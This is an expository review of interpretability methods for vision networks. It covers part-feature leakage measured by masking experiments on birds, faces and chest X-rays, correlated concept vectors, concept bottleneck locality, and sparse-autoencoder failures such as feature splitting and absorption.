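Full leakage gives a difference of 0 in both cases, but correlation lowers the difference early masking can reach from 0.5 to 0.1. The measured scores follow this pattern, with late-masking scores in a similar range for birds and faces and early-masking scores far apart. The gap is smaller on birds because leakage has less to add, so it doesn't mean that less information leaks between their parts.

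The labels probably contribute as well. A classifier that Aniraj and colleagues trained on whole images reached an mAP of 0.35 for bird attributes and 0.72 for facial ones, so the bird scores have less room to differ. Bird annotators also sometimes described parts they couldn't see. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph in which only the head is visible, but the annotator filled in attributes of the body and tail. With no tail pixels to use, a classifier may still predict the tail labels from the head if the annotator guessed from it.

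### Is early masking a fair upper bound?

Aniraj and colleagues treat early masking as an upper bound on specificity, but it changes both the flow of information between parts and the probe's input, which is a summary token instead of the average of patch vectors used with late masking. The change in input could explain some of the difference in the table. Averaging the patch vectors in both conditions would rule this out, and would also allow an early-masking test of SAM and SelfPatch, which have no summary token.

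The networks were also trained on pictures with far more context than an isolated beak or wing, so their features for isolated parts may be worse than those of a network trained on such parts. In that case, the probe for the right part is less accurate than it could be without any leakage, and the measured bound is too low.

The mask can also carry information. PDiscoFormer computes its masks from features of the whole image, and a transformer encodes where each patch lies. A hair region that ends in a straight line above the forehead may indicate a hat, even if the region contains no hat pixels. The outline of a wing can also indicate the bird's pose or body size. Such cues help probes for the wrong parts, which lowers the specificity, but they can also help the probe for the right part. One could measure the effect by running a blank picture through the network with the original masks and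 checking which attributes the probes still predict.

These objections cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on its existence. On faces, the gap is at least 0.18 in all seven comparisons, and unfamiliar inputs or the choice of token seems unlikely to explain all of it. On birds, the gap for MAE is only 0.007, which either could easily explain.

### Chest X-rays and the two-stage model

In chest X-rays, the same finding can appear in different places, so Aniraj and colleagues used another measure. For each finding, they checked whether the region whose probe gave the highest score overlapped the area radiologists had outlined. For RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, the two overlapped in 53 per cent of cases with late masking and 62 per cent with early masking. For DINOv3, the figures were 49 and 57 per cent.

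This test is lenient because a single shared pixel counts as a success. A region can therefore pass with an IoU close to 0, and large regions pass more often than small ones. More than half of RAD-DINO's average gain comes from one of the ten findings, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which rose from 0.40 to 0.90. All the reported pneumothorax values are whole tenths, which suggests the test included only about ten such images. For lung lesions, early masking lowered RAD-DINO's score from 0.43 to 0.36.

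The researchers then built early masking into a two-stage model. The first stage divides the image into parts, and the second processes each part separately and predicts the attributes. Hard masks, which assign every patch to exactly one part, prevent leakage but provide little information for improving the boundaries during training. The best version therefore uses hard masks to compute its predictions and soft, graded masks to compute the training updates.

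| | One stage | Two stages, hard masks | Two stages, hard masks with soft updates | Two stages, soft masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, specificity | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| Faces, specificity | 0.017 | 0.163 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| X-rays, overlap with radiologists | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.28 |

Preventing leakage can't be the only reason for these gains. On faces, soft masks score as high as the best version, although they let some information through. On X-rays, hard masks block all exchange between parts but do no better than the one-stage model. The researchers observed that the version with soft updates found regions covering both lungs, while the others often covered only the left one. Larger regions are more likely to touch a radiologist's outline, so part of the rise to 0.76 may come from their size. Some of the gain over the one-stage model may also come from extra training,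 because the researchers fine-tuned the second stage's network but kept the one-stage network frozen.

The second stage roughly doubles the computation, from 17.2 to 37.8 billion operations per image, and cuts the speed from 310 to 143 images per second. Using only isolated parts also reduced the mAP (out of 100) from 72.0 to 63.5 on faces, but only from 34.7 to 34.2 on birds. Aniraj and colleagues conclude that local features describe the bird attributes well enough, but correlated colours could produce the same result, since an isolated wing still predicts much about the head. Adding the predictions of both stages gave the highest accuracy on all three data sets, but the combined prediction also depends on the leaky features used in the first stage.

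### Concept vectors that point the same way

Even when a network represents two parts separately, the direction a researcher finds for one can include the other. A concept activation vector is a direction in activation space that points from images without a concept towards images with it. Researchers usually take it from the weights of a linear probe. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) used a variant that predicts the activations from the concept's labels. They found that concepts which often occur together, such as smiling and high cheekbones, had similar vectors.

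Suppose a network represents a crown along (1, 0) and a beak along (0, 1), and the labels for the two have a correlation of 0.5, so images with a crown are more likely than average to contain a beak. Fitting the activations to each label separately gives (1, 0.5) for the crown and (0.5, 1) for the beak. These vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, although the network's own directions are orthogonal. A network that represented the parts along (2, 1) and (1, 2) would give the same pair of directions on images where the labels were uncorrelated. Similar vectors alone therefore don't show whether the network's own directions overlap or the parts tend to appear together in the images.

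In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) used generated images of coloured, textured shapes to show how correlations between concepts in the training data affect the concepts' vectors. They trained one network on images in which colour and shape varied independently, another on images in which only triangles could be red, and a third on images in which "red" and "triangle" always occurred together. The similarity between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" rose from one network to the next, and in the third it approached the similarity of a concept with itself. Mutually exclusive colours had opposing vectors, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

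Nicolson and colleagues then measured how often a small step along a concept's vector raises the score of a class. The network trained on images in which every red shape was a triangle appeared to be sensitive to red when scoring the class "striped triangles". They think it probably didn't use the colour, because it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour. This isn't conclusive, since the network could treat red as additional evidence and still recognise triangles of other colours. But the measure can mislead, as in the crown and beak example. If a species score depends only on the crown, a step along the beak's vector (0.5, 1) still raises it, because the vector contains some crown.

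Erogullari and colleagues tried to remove such mixtures by training all vectors together with a penalty for not being orthogonal:

loss = error of the concept vectors + *α* × ‖*CCᵀ* − *I*‖²

The rows of *C* are the concept vectors, and *I* is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero if all vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. The tests used CelebA and artificial birds in which each type of beak came with a particular type of tail 70 per cent of the time. In both cases, the vectors became almost or completely orthogonal and still detected their concepts nearly as well as before on average. But detection improved for "pale skin" and got worse for "young". With a very large *α*, detection dropped sharply overall.

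In one experiment, the researchers added a timestamp to many photographs of blond people and often placed a white box in the same pictures. An attribution map for the original timestamp vector highlighted both the timestamp and the box. After the researchers made the vectors orthogonal, more of the map's relevance fell on the timestamp. The network was the same in both cases, so the merged map came from the choice of vector.

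Orthogonality helps here if the network's own directions are orthogonal. In the network with directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), pushing the vectors apart evenly until they are orthogonal gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the two mixed units. Reading the crown along (1, 0) gives 2 for a crown and 1 for a beak. Doumanoglou and colleagues instead train each reading direction to be orthogonal to the other concepts' writing directions. In this example, the reading directions are (⅔, −⅓) for the crown and (−⅓, ⅔) for the beak. They separate the parts perfectly but aren't orthogonal to each other.

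*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) shows that two concepts must have orthogonal reading directions if changing one concept moves the activations along its own reading direction and must never affect the prediction of the other. A bird classifier doesn't need to meet such a strict condition, because it never has to recognise a sparrow's crown on a waxwing.

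Cosine similarity also gives one score for a pair of concepts, although the features for one may contain more information about the other than the reverse. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) gives the example of gender and profession, modelled with 2 and 28 classes. A single direction for gender can hold little information about 28 professions, but the larger space for professions may still contain information about gender. The measured separation also depended on the method used to estimate each concept's directions.

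### Do concept bottleneck models use the right part?

A concept bottleneck model first predicts scores for named attributes, such as "black bill", and then predicts the species from these scores. Its explanations are useful only if the "black bill" score depends on the bill. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by blacking out parts of birds in photographs. Covering the relevant part changed an attribute's score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour after the researchers had covered the tail.

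The same kind of model behaved differently on artificial images in which each position independently held a square or a triangle. Covering the relevant shape changed the score by 0.500, while covering another changed it by 0.052. Correlations between bird parts are therefore a likely reason for the failure on birds. But even on the artificial images, the researchers could change the scores greatly by searching for the most damaging alterations outside the relevant region.

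Raman and colleagues also prove that an attribute can be easy to predict without its own pixels. Suppose a model already knows *s* other attributes. Each of them has a value that occurs with probability at least *β*, and when that value occurs, it predicts the missing attribute with an error of at most *α*. The overall error is then at most

*α* + (1 − *β*)*ˢ*

With *α* = 0.05, *β* = 0.5 and five known attributes, this is about 0.08, so a model could be 92 per cent accurate without using the part. The second term assumes that the known attributes vary independently, but bird markings don't, so for CUB the formula is more an illustration than an estimate.

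The usual way of labelling birds makes the correlation perfect. Saralajew and colleagues explain that most concept bottleneck models on CUB use one list of attributes per species, decided by majority vote. If most photographs of a species show a red wing, all of them are labelled "red wing", even those where the wing is hidden. A model that recognises the species from its head can then predict every attribute correctly. These species-level labels match the original annotations of individual photographs only about 82 per cent of the time.

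To find out how much species information came from outside the relevant parts, they replaced a standard ResNet-50 with BagNet, a similar network whose features each depend on only a small patch of the image. A probe's accuracy at identifying species from the attribute scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent. A classifier given only the annotators' labels for each photograph reached 37.5 per cent. This suggests that mixing across positions also matters in convolutional networks, which Aniraj and colleagues did not test.

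But local features didn't ensure that each score came from the right part. With species-level labels, BagNet's scores for attributes of the body, wing and tail often depended on the head. The head predicted these labels well enough without information about other parts leaking into its features. Early masking has the same limitation, because it controls what each part's features contain but not which part a classifier uses.

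Other researchers have tried to tie attributes to their parts during training. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) shows examples in which the Grad-CAM maps of earlier models cover irrelevant regions or several parts, while those of its own model mostly cover the right part. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) assigns each attribute to a part in advance and uses a few key points to train the model to locate that part. With key points for less than 1 per cent of the training images, the model reached about three quarters of the pointing accuracy it reached with key points for all of them. Adding more key points hardly changed species accuracy, which is therefore a poor measure of whether the model finds the right parts. If the model computes its features by late masking, attention can point exactly at the wing while the features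 there also describe the head.

### Information that is present but unused

A probe can also detect information that the network does not use for its answer. Suppose the features at the head's position contain one number for the head and another for the wing, and the species score gives the head's number a weight of 1 and the wing's number a weight of 0. A probe could predict the wing's attributes perfectly from this position, but changing the wing's number would not change the score.

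Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, used a network that detects skin cancer to test whether probes make this mistake. They inserted the image of a microscope lens into some test photographs. No training photograph had contained one, so the network couldn't have learned to rely on it. As they made the lens more common in photographs of melanoma, raising the correlation from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe gave it more importance, up to 12 per cent of the total for all concepts, even though the network hadn't changed. The probe could predict the lens from the network's evidence for melanoma.

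Their own method, ICON, instead calculates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. By this measure, the lens explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the last two layers. In simulated data with known answers, ICON's error in the last hidden layer was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative, on a scale where 1 is complete disagreement. However, ICON assigns variation shared by several concepts to the strongest one. If a bird classifier used both the crown and the beak, and the two nearly always occurred together, ICON could assign most of the variation they explain to only one of them.

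Covering a part and measuring how the answer changes is a more direct test of whether the network uses that part, but it can miss a part that the network does use. If the tail and the body both indicate a brown tail, either may be enough on its own, so covering the tail changes the answer little. The small effects that Raman and colleagues measured on birds therefore show that the tail wasn't necessary for the prediction, but the model may still have used it when it was visible.

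The leakage results of Aniraj and colleagues also concern what information is present in the features. Most of the networks they probed did not predict bird or face attributes until the researchers trained a classifier on their features. Leakage is still a serious problem for part-based models built on such networks, because their classifiers learn from the same features as the probe and can use any information it detects.

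## Does dictionary learning recover the parts that people name?

Dictionary learning recovers some of the attributes that people name, but it usually spreads each one over several learned features, and a linear probe trained on labels recovers them much better. The method writes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list called the dictionary. It works without labels, so it could find a direction for a crown or a beak that no single unit represents. But the rule that keeps the sums short can itself split or merge features.

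### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most researchers do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a list *z* of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. The decoder then uses these numbers as weights to rebuild *h* as a sum of directions:

*z* = σ(*E*(*h* − *b*))

*h*′ = *Dz* + *b*

The columns of *D* form the dictionary. A latent is one of these columns together with its entry in *z*. *E* is the encoder's weight matrix, *b* is a list of constants, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The dictionary size is the number of latents, usually larger than the number of units in the layer.

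The original version uses a ReLU for σ and adds a penalty on the sum of the activations, the L1 penalty:

loss = ‖*h* − *h*′‖² + *λ* Σ *z*ᵢ

The triangle of crown, beak and eye spot shows why this should undo superposition. Suppose the three features lie 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, with one of them on an axis, and each input contains only one feature at strength 1. A dictionary with the three true directions uses one latent per input, with an activation of 1. A dictionary with latents along the positive and negative axes would reconstruct every input equally well, but it would use two latents for each of the other two features. Their activations of 0.87 and 0.5 add up to 1.37, so the penalty is lower for the true directions.

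The penalty also shrinks every activation and sets weak ones to zero, because the loss for a latent with true strength *a* is lowest at *a* − *λ*/2. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) also mentions dead latents, which stop responding to any input. A top-k SAE avoids the penalty by keeping only the *k* largest activations for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, in which the first few latents must also work without the rest.

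### When are the learned directions the true ones?

Cui and colleagues studied this question in a simplified SAE whose encoder and decoder share their weights. They present a proof that the true directions give the lowest loss if no two directions overlap positively and the true features are so sparse that two almost never occur together. They conclude that this solution is unique if the SAE also has exactly one latent per feature.

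Their analysis leaves out the sparsity penalty, and the uniqueness result seems to need a rule such as top-k to replace it. Suppose four true features point both ways along two perpendicular axes. With a ReLU alone, rotating all four latents by 45 degrees still lets them rebuild every point in the plane exactly. Only a limit on the number or size of the activations makes the true directions better than the rotated ones.

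An SAE can also have a low reconstruction error without recovering the features. In the triangle with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, even an SAE with the correct directions loses the two weaker features. The squared error is 0.5 for the features but only 0.03 for the activations, and the training loss includes only the second. Cui and colleagues reduce this problem by giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that many features share, which made the latents more selective in their experiments.

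Giving the SAE a separate vector for each image patch, instead of one for the whole photograph, brings bird parts closer to the sparsity that the proof requires. Intra-object leakage, where a patch's vector also carries information about other parts of the same bird, can undo this.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) list three known failures of SAEs: feature splitting, feature absorption and feature composition.

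In feature splitting, one concept splits into several specialised latents. Klotz and colleagues credit this finding to a 2023 study of a language model by Bricken and colleagues. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. With birds, a latent for striped crowns might split into one for front views and another for side views. A larger dictionary has room for these specialised latents, and each can fit its own cases more closely than a general one.

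Feature absorption can occur when one concept implies another, as "black-striped crown" implies "crown". The "crown" latent may then respond to every crown except black-striped ones, which a more specialised latent represents instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with four artificial features, one of which could occur only alongside a more general one. The general feature's latent switched off whenever the specific feature appeared, and the specific latent's direction became the sum of both features' directions.

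Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss. Suppose both features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions of length 1. With separate latents, the activations for a black-striped crown add up to 2. A single latent along the sum of the two directions rebuilds the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. In practice, the gaps can look arbitrary. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a latent that responds to 95 per cent of the words that start with S and misses the rest.

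In feature composition, concepts that often occur together share one latent. Klotz and colleagues credit this idea to a 2024 survey by Wattenberg and Viégas. As in the calculation for absorption, if the network represents the white-crowned sparrow's crown and beak along perpendicular directions, using one latent for both lowers the sum of activations from 2 to 1.41. An SAE can therefore merge two parts that the network represents separately.

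A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily separate the crown and beak again. With three latents available, the penalty is lowest when one latent represents the crown and beak together, one represents a crown alone, and one represents a beak alone. The "crown" latent then responds only when the beak is hidden.

These failures would affect attribution maps of single latents in different ways:

| Failure | Example | Map of a single latent |
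|---|---|---|
| splitting by view | crowns from the front and from the side | covers the whole crown, but only in some photographs |
| splitting by piece | front and back of the crown | covers a piece of the crown |
| absorption | "crown" latent misses black-striped crowns | blank for the white-crowned sparrow |
| composition | crown and beak share a latent | covers both parts |

Absorption and splitting by view don't necessarily lower a best-map score, because another latent's map can still cover the crown. But both make it harder to rely on a single "crown latent" for every photograph.

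### Do two training runs find the same latents?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30 per cent of their features. SAEs with a ReLU and the L1 penalty were more stable than top-k SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

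Dictionaries for image networks appear to be more stable, though the measurements differ. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained two top-k SAEs for each of six vision transformers. They counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5, and between 50 and 84 per cent of the features in the first dictionary had a match in the second. This criterion is loose, because one run could merge two parts that the other separates and the features could still match. For example, a feature for a crown and beak together has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a feature for the crown alone, if the two parts have perpendicular directions of equal length.

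For each latent, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a similar one would reappear in another run (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). Stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the network's predictions. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns.

Unstable latents can still reflect real structure. In artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues found that different runs can recover the same low-dimensional space but divide it differently. For example, the direction in which a bird's head points might take up a plane in activation space. One run could place its latents at "left" and "up", and another at "upper left" and "upper right". An attribution map for a single latent would then depend on the random seed, even though both runs recovered the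 same plane.

### Matching latents to bird attributes

Klotz and colleagues tested whether SAE latents match attributes that people have labelled. They used the CUB bird photographs, with 312 attributes such as a cone-shaped bill or a striped breast, and COCO photographs of everyday scenes, with 80 kinds of object. They trained top-k, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the final class token from two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. This token is a single vector that summarises the whole image, so the test shows whether a latent responds to photographs with a striped breast, but not whether it responds at the breast's location in the image.

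They treated each latent as either on or off in a photograph and compared it with the labels. If *P* is precision and *R* is recall, now calculated over photographs instead of pixels, the match is

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A single latent is a poor match for a concept that has split. Klotz and colleagues therefore also built groups of latents, which they call coalitions, with at most three members in the main tests. Their algorithm picks one latent, removes the photographs it covers from the target, picks the latent that best matches what remains, and stops when another latent no longer raises *F*₁. To choose each latent, it can use a score that gives precision more weight:

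*F*_β = (1 + *β*²)*PR* / (*β*²*P* + *R*), with *β* below 1

Suppose photographs 1 to 6 out of ten show a striped crown, and the SAE has three relevant latents:

| Latent | Active in photographs | *F*₁ | *F*₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| striped crown from the front | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| striped crown from the side | 4, 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| striped feathers anywhere | 1–5, 7, 8, 9 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

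The single latent with the highest *F*₁ is "striped feathers anywhere", at 0.71. If the algorithm starts with it, only photograph 6 remains, and the search ends because no latent covers that photograph. With *F*₀.₅, the algorithm starts with "striped crown from the front". Photographs 4, 5 and 6 remain, and "striped crown from the side" matches them best. The two latents together cover photographs 1 to 5 with no false alarms, which gives an *F*₁ of 0.91.

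The algorithm counts a coalition as on if at least one of its latents is on. This works for a concept that has split into cases, such as front and side views, but not for one that needs two latents at the same time. Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a striped belly that has split into one latent for stripes and one for the belly. Suppose "stripes" is on in photographs 1 to 6, "belly" is on in 4 to 9, and only 4 to 6 show a striped belly. Requiring both latents would give a perfect match, but accepting either one gives an *F*₁ of 0.5, which is worse than the 0.67 of each latent alone. An SAE that represents patterns and parts separately could therefore get a low score for attributes that combine the two.

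Larger dictionaries are also more likely to produce a match by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that an untrained SAE's scores rose steadily with its size, so they subtracted the untrained score from the trained one. The overlap scores in the bird study had the same problem when they took the best of many maps, but the study made no such correction.

Coalitions consistently matched the labels better than single latents, for both networks and both collections of images. With *F*₁ as the selection rule, the uncorrected advantage is partly guaranteed, because the algorithm starts with the best single latent and adds another only if the score rises. But the advantage remained after Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE matched in the same way. Precision-weighted selection usually did best. When they allowed up to 20 latents, half of the bird attributes used at most five,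 and very few needed more than ten.

All SAEs scored well below the linear probes that Klotz and colleagues trained on the same CLIP vectors to predict the bird attributes. The probes have an advantage because they learn from the labels and can use the whole vector. Still, the comparison shows that the vectors contain information about the attributes that a few SAE latents don't reproduce.

In some mismatches, the latents seemed to detect a colour but not its location. Those matched to "orange upperparts", for example, also responded to birds with orange underparts. Purple underparts are rare in the collection, and none of the four photographs that most strongly activated the latents matched to "purple underparts" showed them.

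Larger dictionaries didn't always improve matching. For CLIP and the bird attributes, BatchTopK was best with 512 latents and Matryoshka with 256, while top-k improved up to 2,048 and JumpReLU up to 4,096. CLIP's vector has at least 768 dimensions, more than the number of latents in the best BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries. SAEs were originally used to separate more features than a vector has dimensions, which dictionaries this small can't do.

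The decline in larger dictionaries may also come from too little data. CUB's standard training set has about 6,000 photographs, and each supplies only one vector, so the largest dictionary had fewer than two training vectors per latent. Klotz and colleagues suspect overfitting because the reconstruction error on test photographs rose with dictionary size for these two types of SAE. On COCO, which is larger and more varied, their matching scores stayed stable or continued to improve.

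### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent can match an attribute's label by responding to something that usually appears with the attribute. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. In one pair, a bird's breast changes from plain to spotted while its pose and the background stay the same. After checking the pairs, they kept 2,933 bird pairs covering 43 attributes and 2,534 COCO pairs in which the generator had removed one kind of object from one of the images.

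If a coalition truly detects "spotted breast", it should switch on after this edit, and the coalition for "plain breast" should switch off. The perturbation score is the average change for the added attribute minus the average change for the removed one:

score = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

Suppose in 100 such pairs, the "spotted" coalition switches on 40 times and off 10 times, and the "plain" coalition switches off 35 times and on 10 times. The average changes are 0.30 and −0.25, so the score is 0.55. The maximum is 2 for birds and 1 for COCO, where the edits only remove objects. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero, but some common interpretability measures hardly distinguished them from trained ones.

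With CLIP and bird photographs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that matched the labels better also tended to respond better to the edits. For top-k SAEs, however, matching scores rose with dictionary size while perturbation scores peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the perturbation scores of all types except Matryoshka eventually declined as the dictionaries grew, even though the latents still matched the labels well. The declines were milder with DINOv2, and its Matryoshka perturbation score on birds was highest in the largest dictionaries.

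Latents that detect whole species would explain the result for top-k SAEs. If three species in the collection have a spotted breast, a coalition of three species latents matches the label well. But adding spots to a different bird doesn't turn it into one of those species, so none of the latents activates. Klotz and colleagues found a similar confusion in COCO, where a latent matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes in general, including one with no visible ball.

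Klotz and colleagues call the drift low for attributes that the edit left alone, but coalitions for those attributes still switched on or off in 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for COCO. The image generator may have caused some of this drift. When the researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic check, they rejected about 11 per cent.

### Separate latents with shared effects

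In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared what a latent detects, which they tested by changing the input, with what it does, which they tested by changing the latent itself. They used language models, where they could generate sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They measured mergers with the disentanglement score and splits with the completeness score, both introduced by Eastwood and colleagues. Most latents were sensitive to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. A probe's accuracy generally stopped improving once it used about ten of them.

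Probes trained on labels again found the concepts better than SAEs did. Mueller and colleagues also made two concepts occur together increasingly often in the training data. Probes performed well until the correlation exceeded 0.5, and they remained better than the SAEs up to 0.9. Many bird markings are so closely tied to a species that a probe could have trouble separating them too.

Next, the researchers set the latent that best matched each concept to five times its highest activation. This strengthened the intended concept but also changed several others. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the summed effects on values of other concepts, such as past tense or positive sentiment. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. A ratio of 0.5 means that the side effects added up to twice the intended effect, so with seven to nine other values, each side effect was on average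 about a quarter as large as the intended one. Activations this far outside the normal range may exaggerate the side effects.

When the researchers changed two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. The latents therefore didn't interfere with each other, even though each affected several concepts. Similarly, in a bird classifier, strengthening a latent that responds only to crowns might also raise a beak attribute's score because later layers associate the two.

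### Can people tell what a latent responds to?

A latent can make sense to people even if it doesn't match a word on an annotator's list. Colin and colleagues tested this with 377 participants and SAEs trained on the patch vectors of six vision transformers. Two of the transformers had learned from labelled photographs. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were foundation models, which companies train on very large image collections for general use.

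Participants saw a computer-generated picture and nine photographs that strongly activated a latent, with heat maps of where it responded. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the latent to respond. In another, they described the latent in their own words. The clicks were scored from 0 to 100, with 50 as chance:

| Network | Median score for clicks | Latents with a match in a second run |
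|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labelled photographs) | 86.0 | 80.4% |
| ViT-S (labelled photographs) | 80.3 | 64.6% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 50.1% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 76.6% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 83.7% |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the labelled network of the same size. Participants also agreed less when describing the foundation models' latents. When the researchers scored the clicks against heat maps from another method, ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S fell to fourth. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's latents but located them least accurately.

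The networks whose latents responded in small, well-defined areas had the highest scores. With only six networks, this correlation can't show that local responses make latents easier to understand. A high score also doesn't show that a latent matches a single named part, because a participant can learn to click on the head for a latent that merges the crown and the beak.

Names based on example images can also be wrong. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the five images that most strongly activated a latent and asked for a description. For one latent, it described a bird on a branch among blossoms. They then showed the vision network a blank image, added the latent's direction to the network's activations at every position, and asked the language model again. It described thin, intertwined branches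 with berries. Most of the top images probably contained both the bird and the branches, so it was impossible to tell from the images alone which one the latent detected.

Ferrando and colleagues also used a segmentation model to outline whatever each description named. The average IoU between these outlines and the areas where the latents were active was only about 0.2. The researchers counted even weak activations, which may have enlarged the active areas and lowered the score. Still, the result suggests that a low IoU is common even when the description was written for the latent rather than taken from an expert's list of parts.

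### Finer features or artefacts of sparsity?

On an optimistic reading, latents that don't match a named part often show finer distinctions that the network really makes. Treating front and side views of crowns differently may help a network, just as the four "button" units studied by Achtibat and colleagues had different effects on the answer. The human study gives this reading some support, because leaving out latents without a match in a second run changed a network's median click score by at most 3.3 points. The unstable latents therefore seem about as easy to locate as the stable ones.

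A sceptic could argue that the SAE's training objective itself creates many of these distinctions. The evidence is strongest for absorption, because Chanin and colleagues used artificial data whose true features they knew. The gaps still appeared, and they lowered the loss, so better training wouldn't remove them.

Experiments on image networks also show that the sparsity rule affects how selective the latents are. Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty to a top-k SAE to weaken the activations the SAE would discard. For a transformer trained on labelled photographs, the average similarity between images that activate the same latent rose from 0.35 to 0.47, while reconstruction quality hardly changed. The network was the same, so the difference came from the SAE.

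Klotz and colleagues found that this similarity measure barely distinguishes trained from untrained SAEs, but Jacquier and colleagues also saw an improvement in a second measure. The share of images activating a latent that belong to its most common class rose from 24 to 38 per cent on average. However, this measure favours latents for whole classes. A latent for beaks would score poorly because many kinds of birds have beaks.

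The evidence supports the sceptical reading for absorption and leaves the question open for splitting. If an SAE has separate latents for front and side views of a crown, the network may use the two views differently, or the SAE may have split a single feature to reconstruct the activations more accurately. The latents look the same in both cases. A missing "crown" latent is only weak evidence that the network has no crown feature, because absorption or composition can hide the feature, and probes recover attributes that the latents don't match.

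## How can one tell whether the network, the method or the mask caused a low score?

It takes several checks, because different causes can produce the same IoU. For the split wing stripes and the merged beak and crown in the bird study, most of these checks are still missing. The main possible causes are:

- The network ignores the part.
- The network splits the part over several units or features.
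- The network merges the part with another.
- The method splits a part that the network keeps whole, or merges parts that the network keeps separate.
- The map is too coarse, or the threshold doesn't suit it.
- The expert's outline groups regions that the task doesn't require the network to group.

If a network treats two wing stripes separately and an expert outlines them together, the same mismatch can be described as the network splitting one part or as the expert's outline being too broad. Measurements of the network can show that it recognises the species without grouping the stripes, but they cannot prove the expert's grouping wrong.

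In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two meanings of a correct explanation. It can identify the features that determine the label, or the features that influence the network's prediction, including misleading ones. Expert masks are closer to the first, but attribution maps are meant to show the second. A map can therefore be perfectly accurate about the network and still have a low overlap score.

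### Maps that are too coarse

Many attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, enlarge a small map to the size of the photograph. *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the enlarged map can highlight regions that contributed nothing and lose small regions that did contribute. In the paper's examples, a square, a triangle and a circle all produced the same enlarged map. This short workshop paper does not give error rates.

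Suppose a map of 7 by 7 cells covers a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so that each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The network uses a part of 20 by 20 pixels, and the map highlights exactly the cells that the part touches. If the part lies inside one cell, the IoU between the part and the highlighted region is 400/1,024, or 0.39. If it lies where four cells meet, the IoU is 400/4,096, or 0.10. Moving the part by a few pixels can therefore cut the score to a quarter. Enlarging the map smoothly and raising the threshold can shrink the highlighted region, but they can't restore the part's shape.

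Enlarging a network's features causes similar errors. *PixelUp* (2026), which proposes a new way to enlarge them, shows that earlier methods let features bleed across object boundaries and thin objects disappear into their surroundings. A linear probe applied at each pixel reproduces these errors. If such a probe misses a thin wing stripe, the network may still have represented it.

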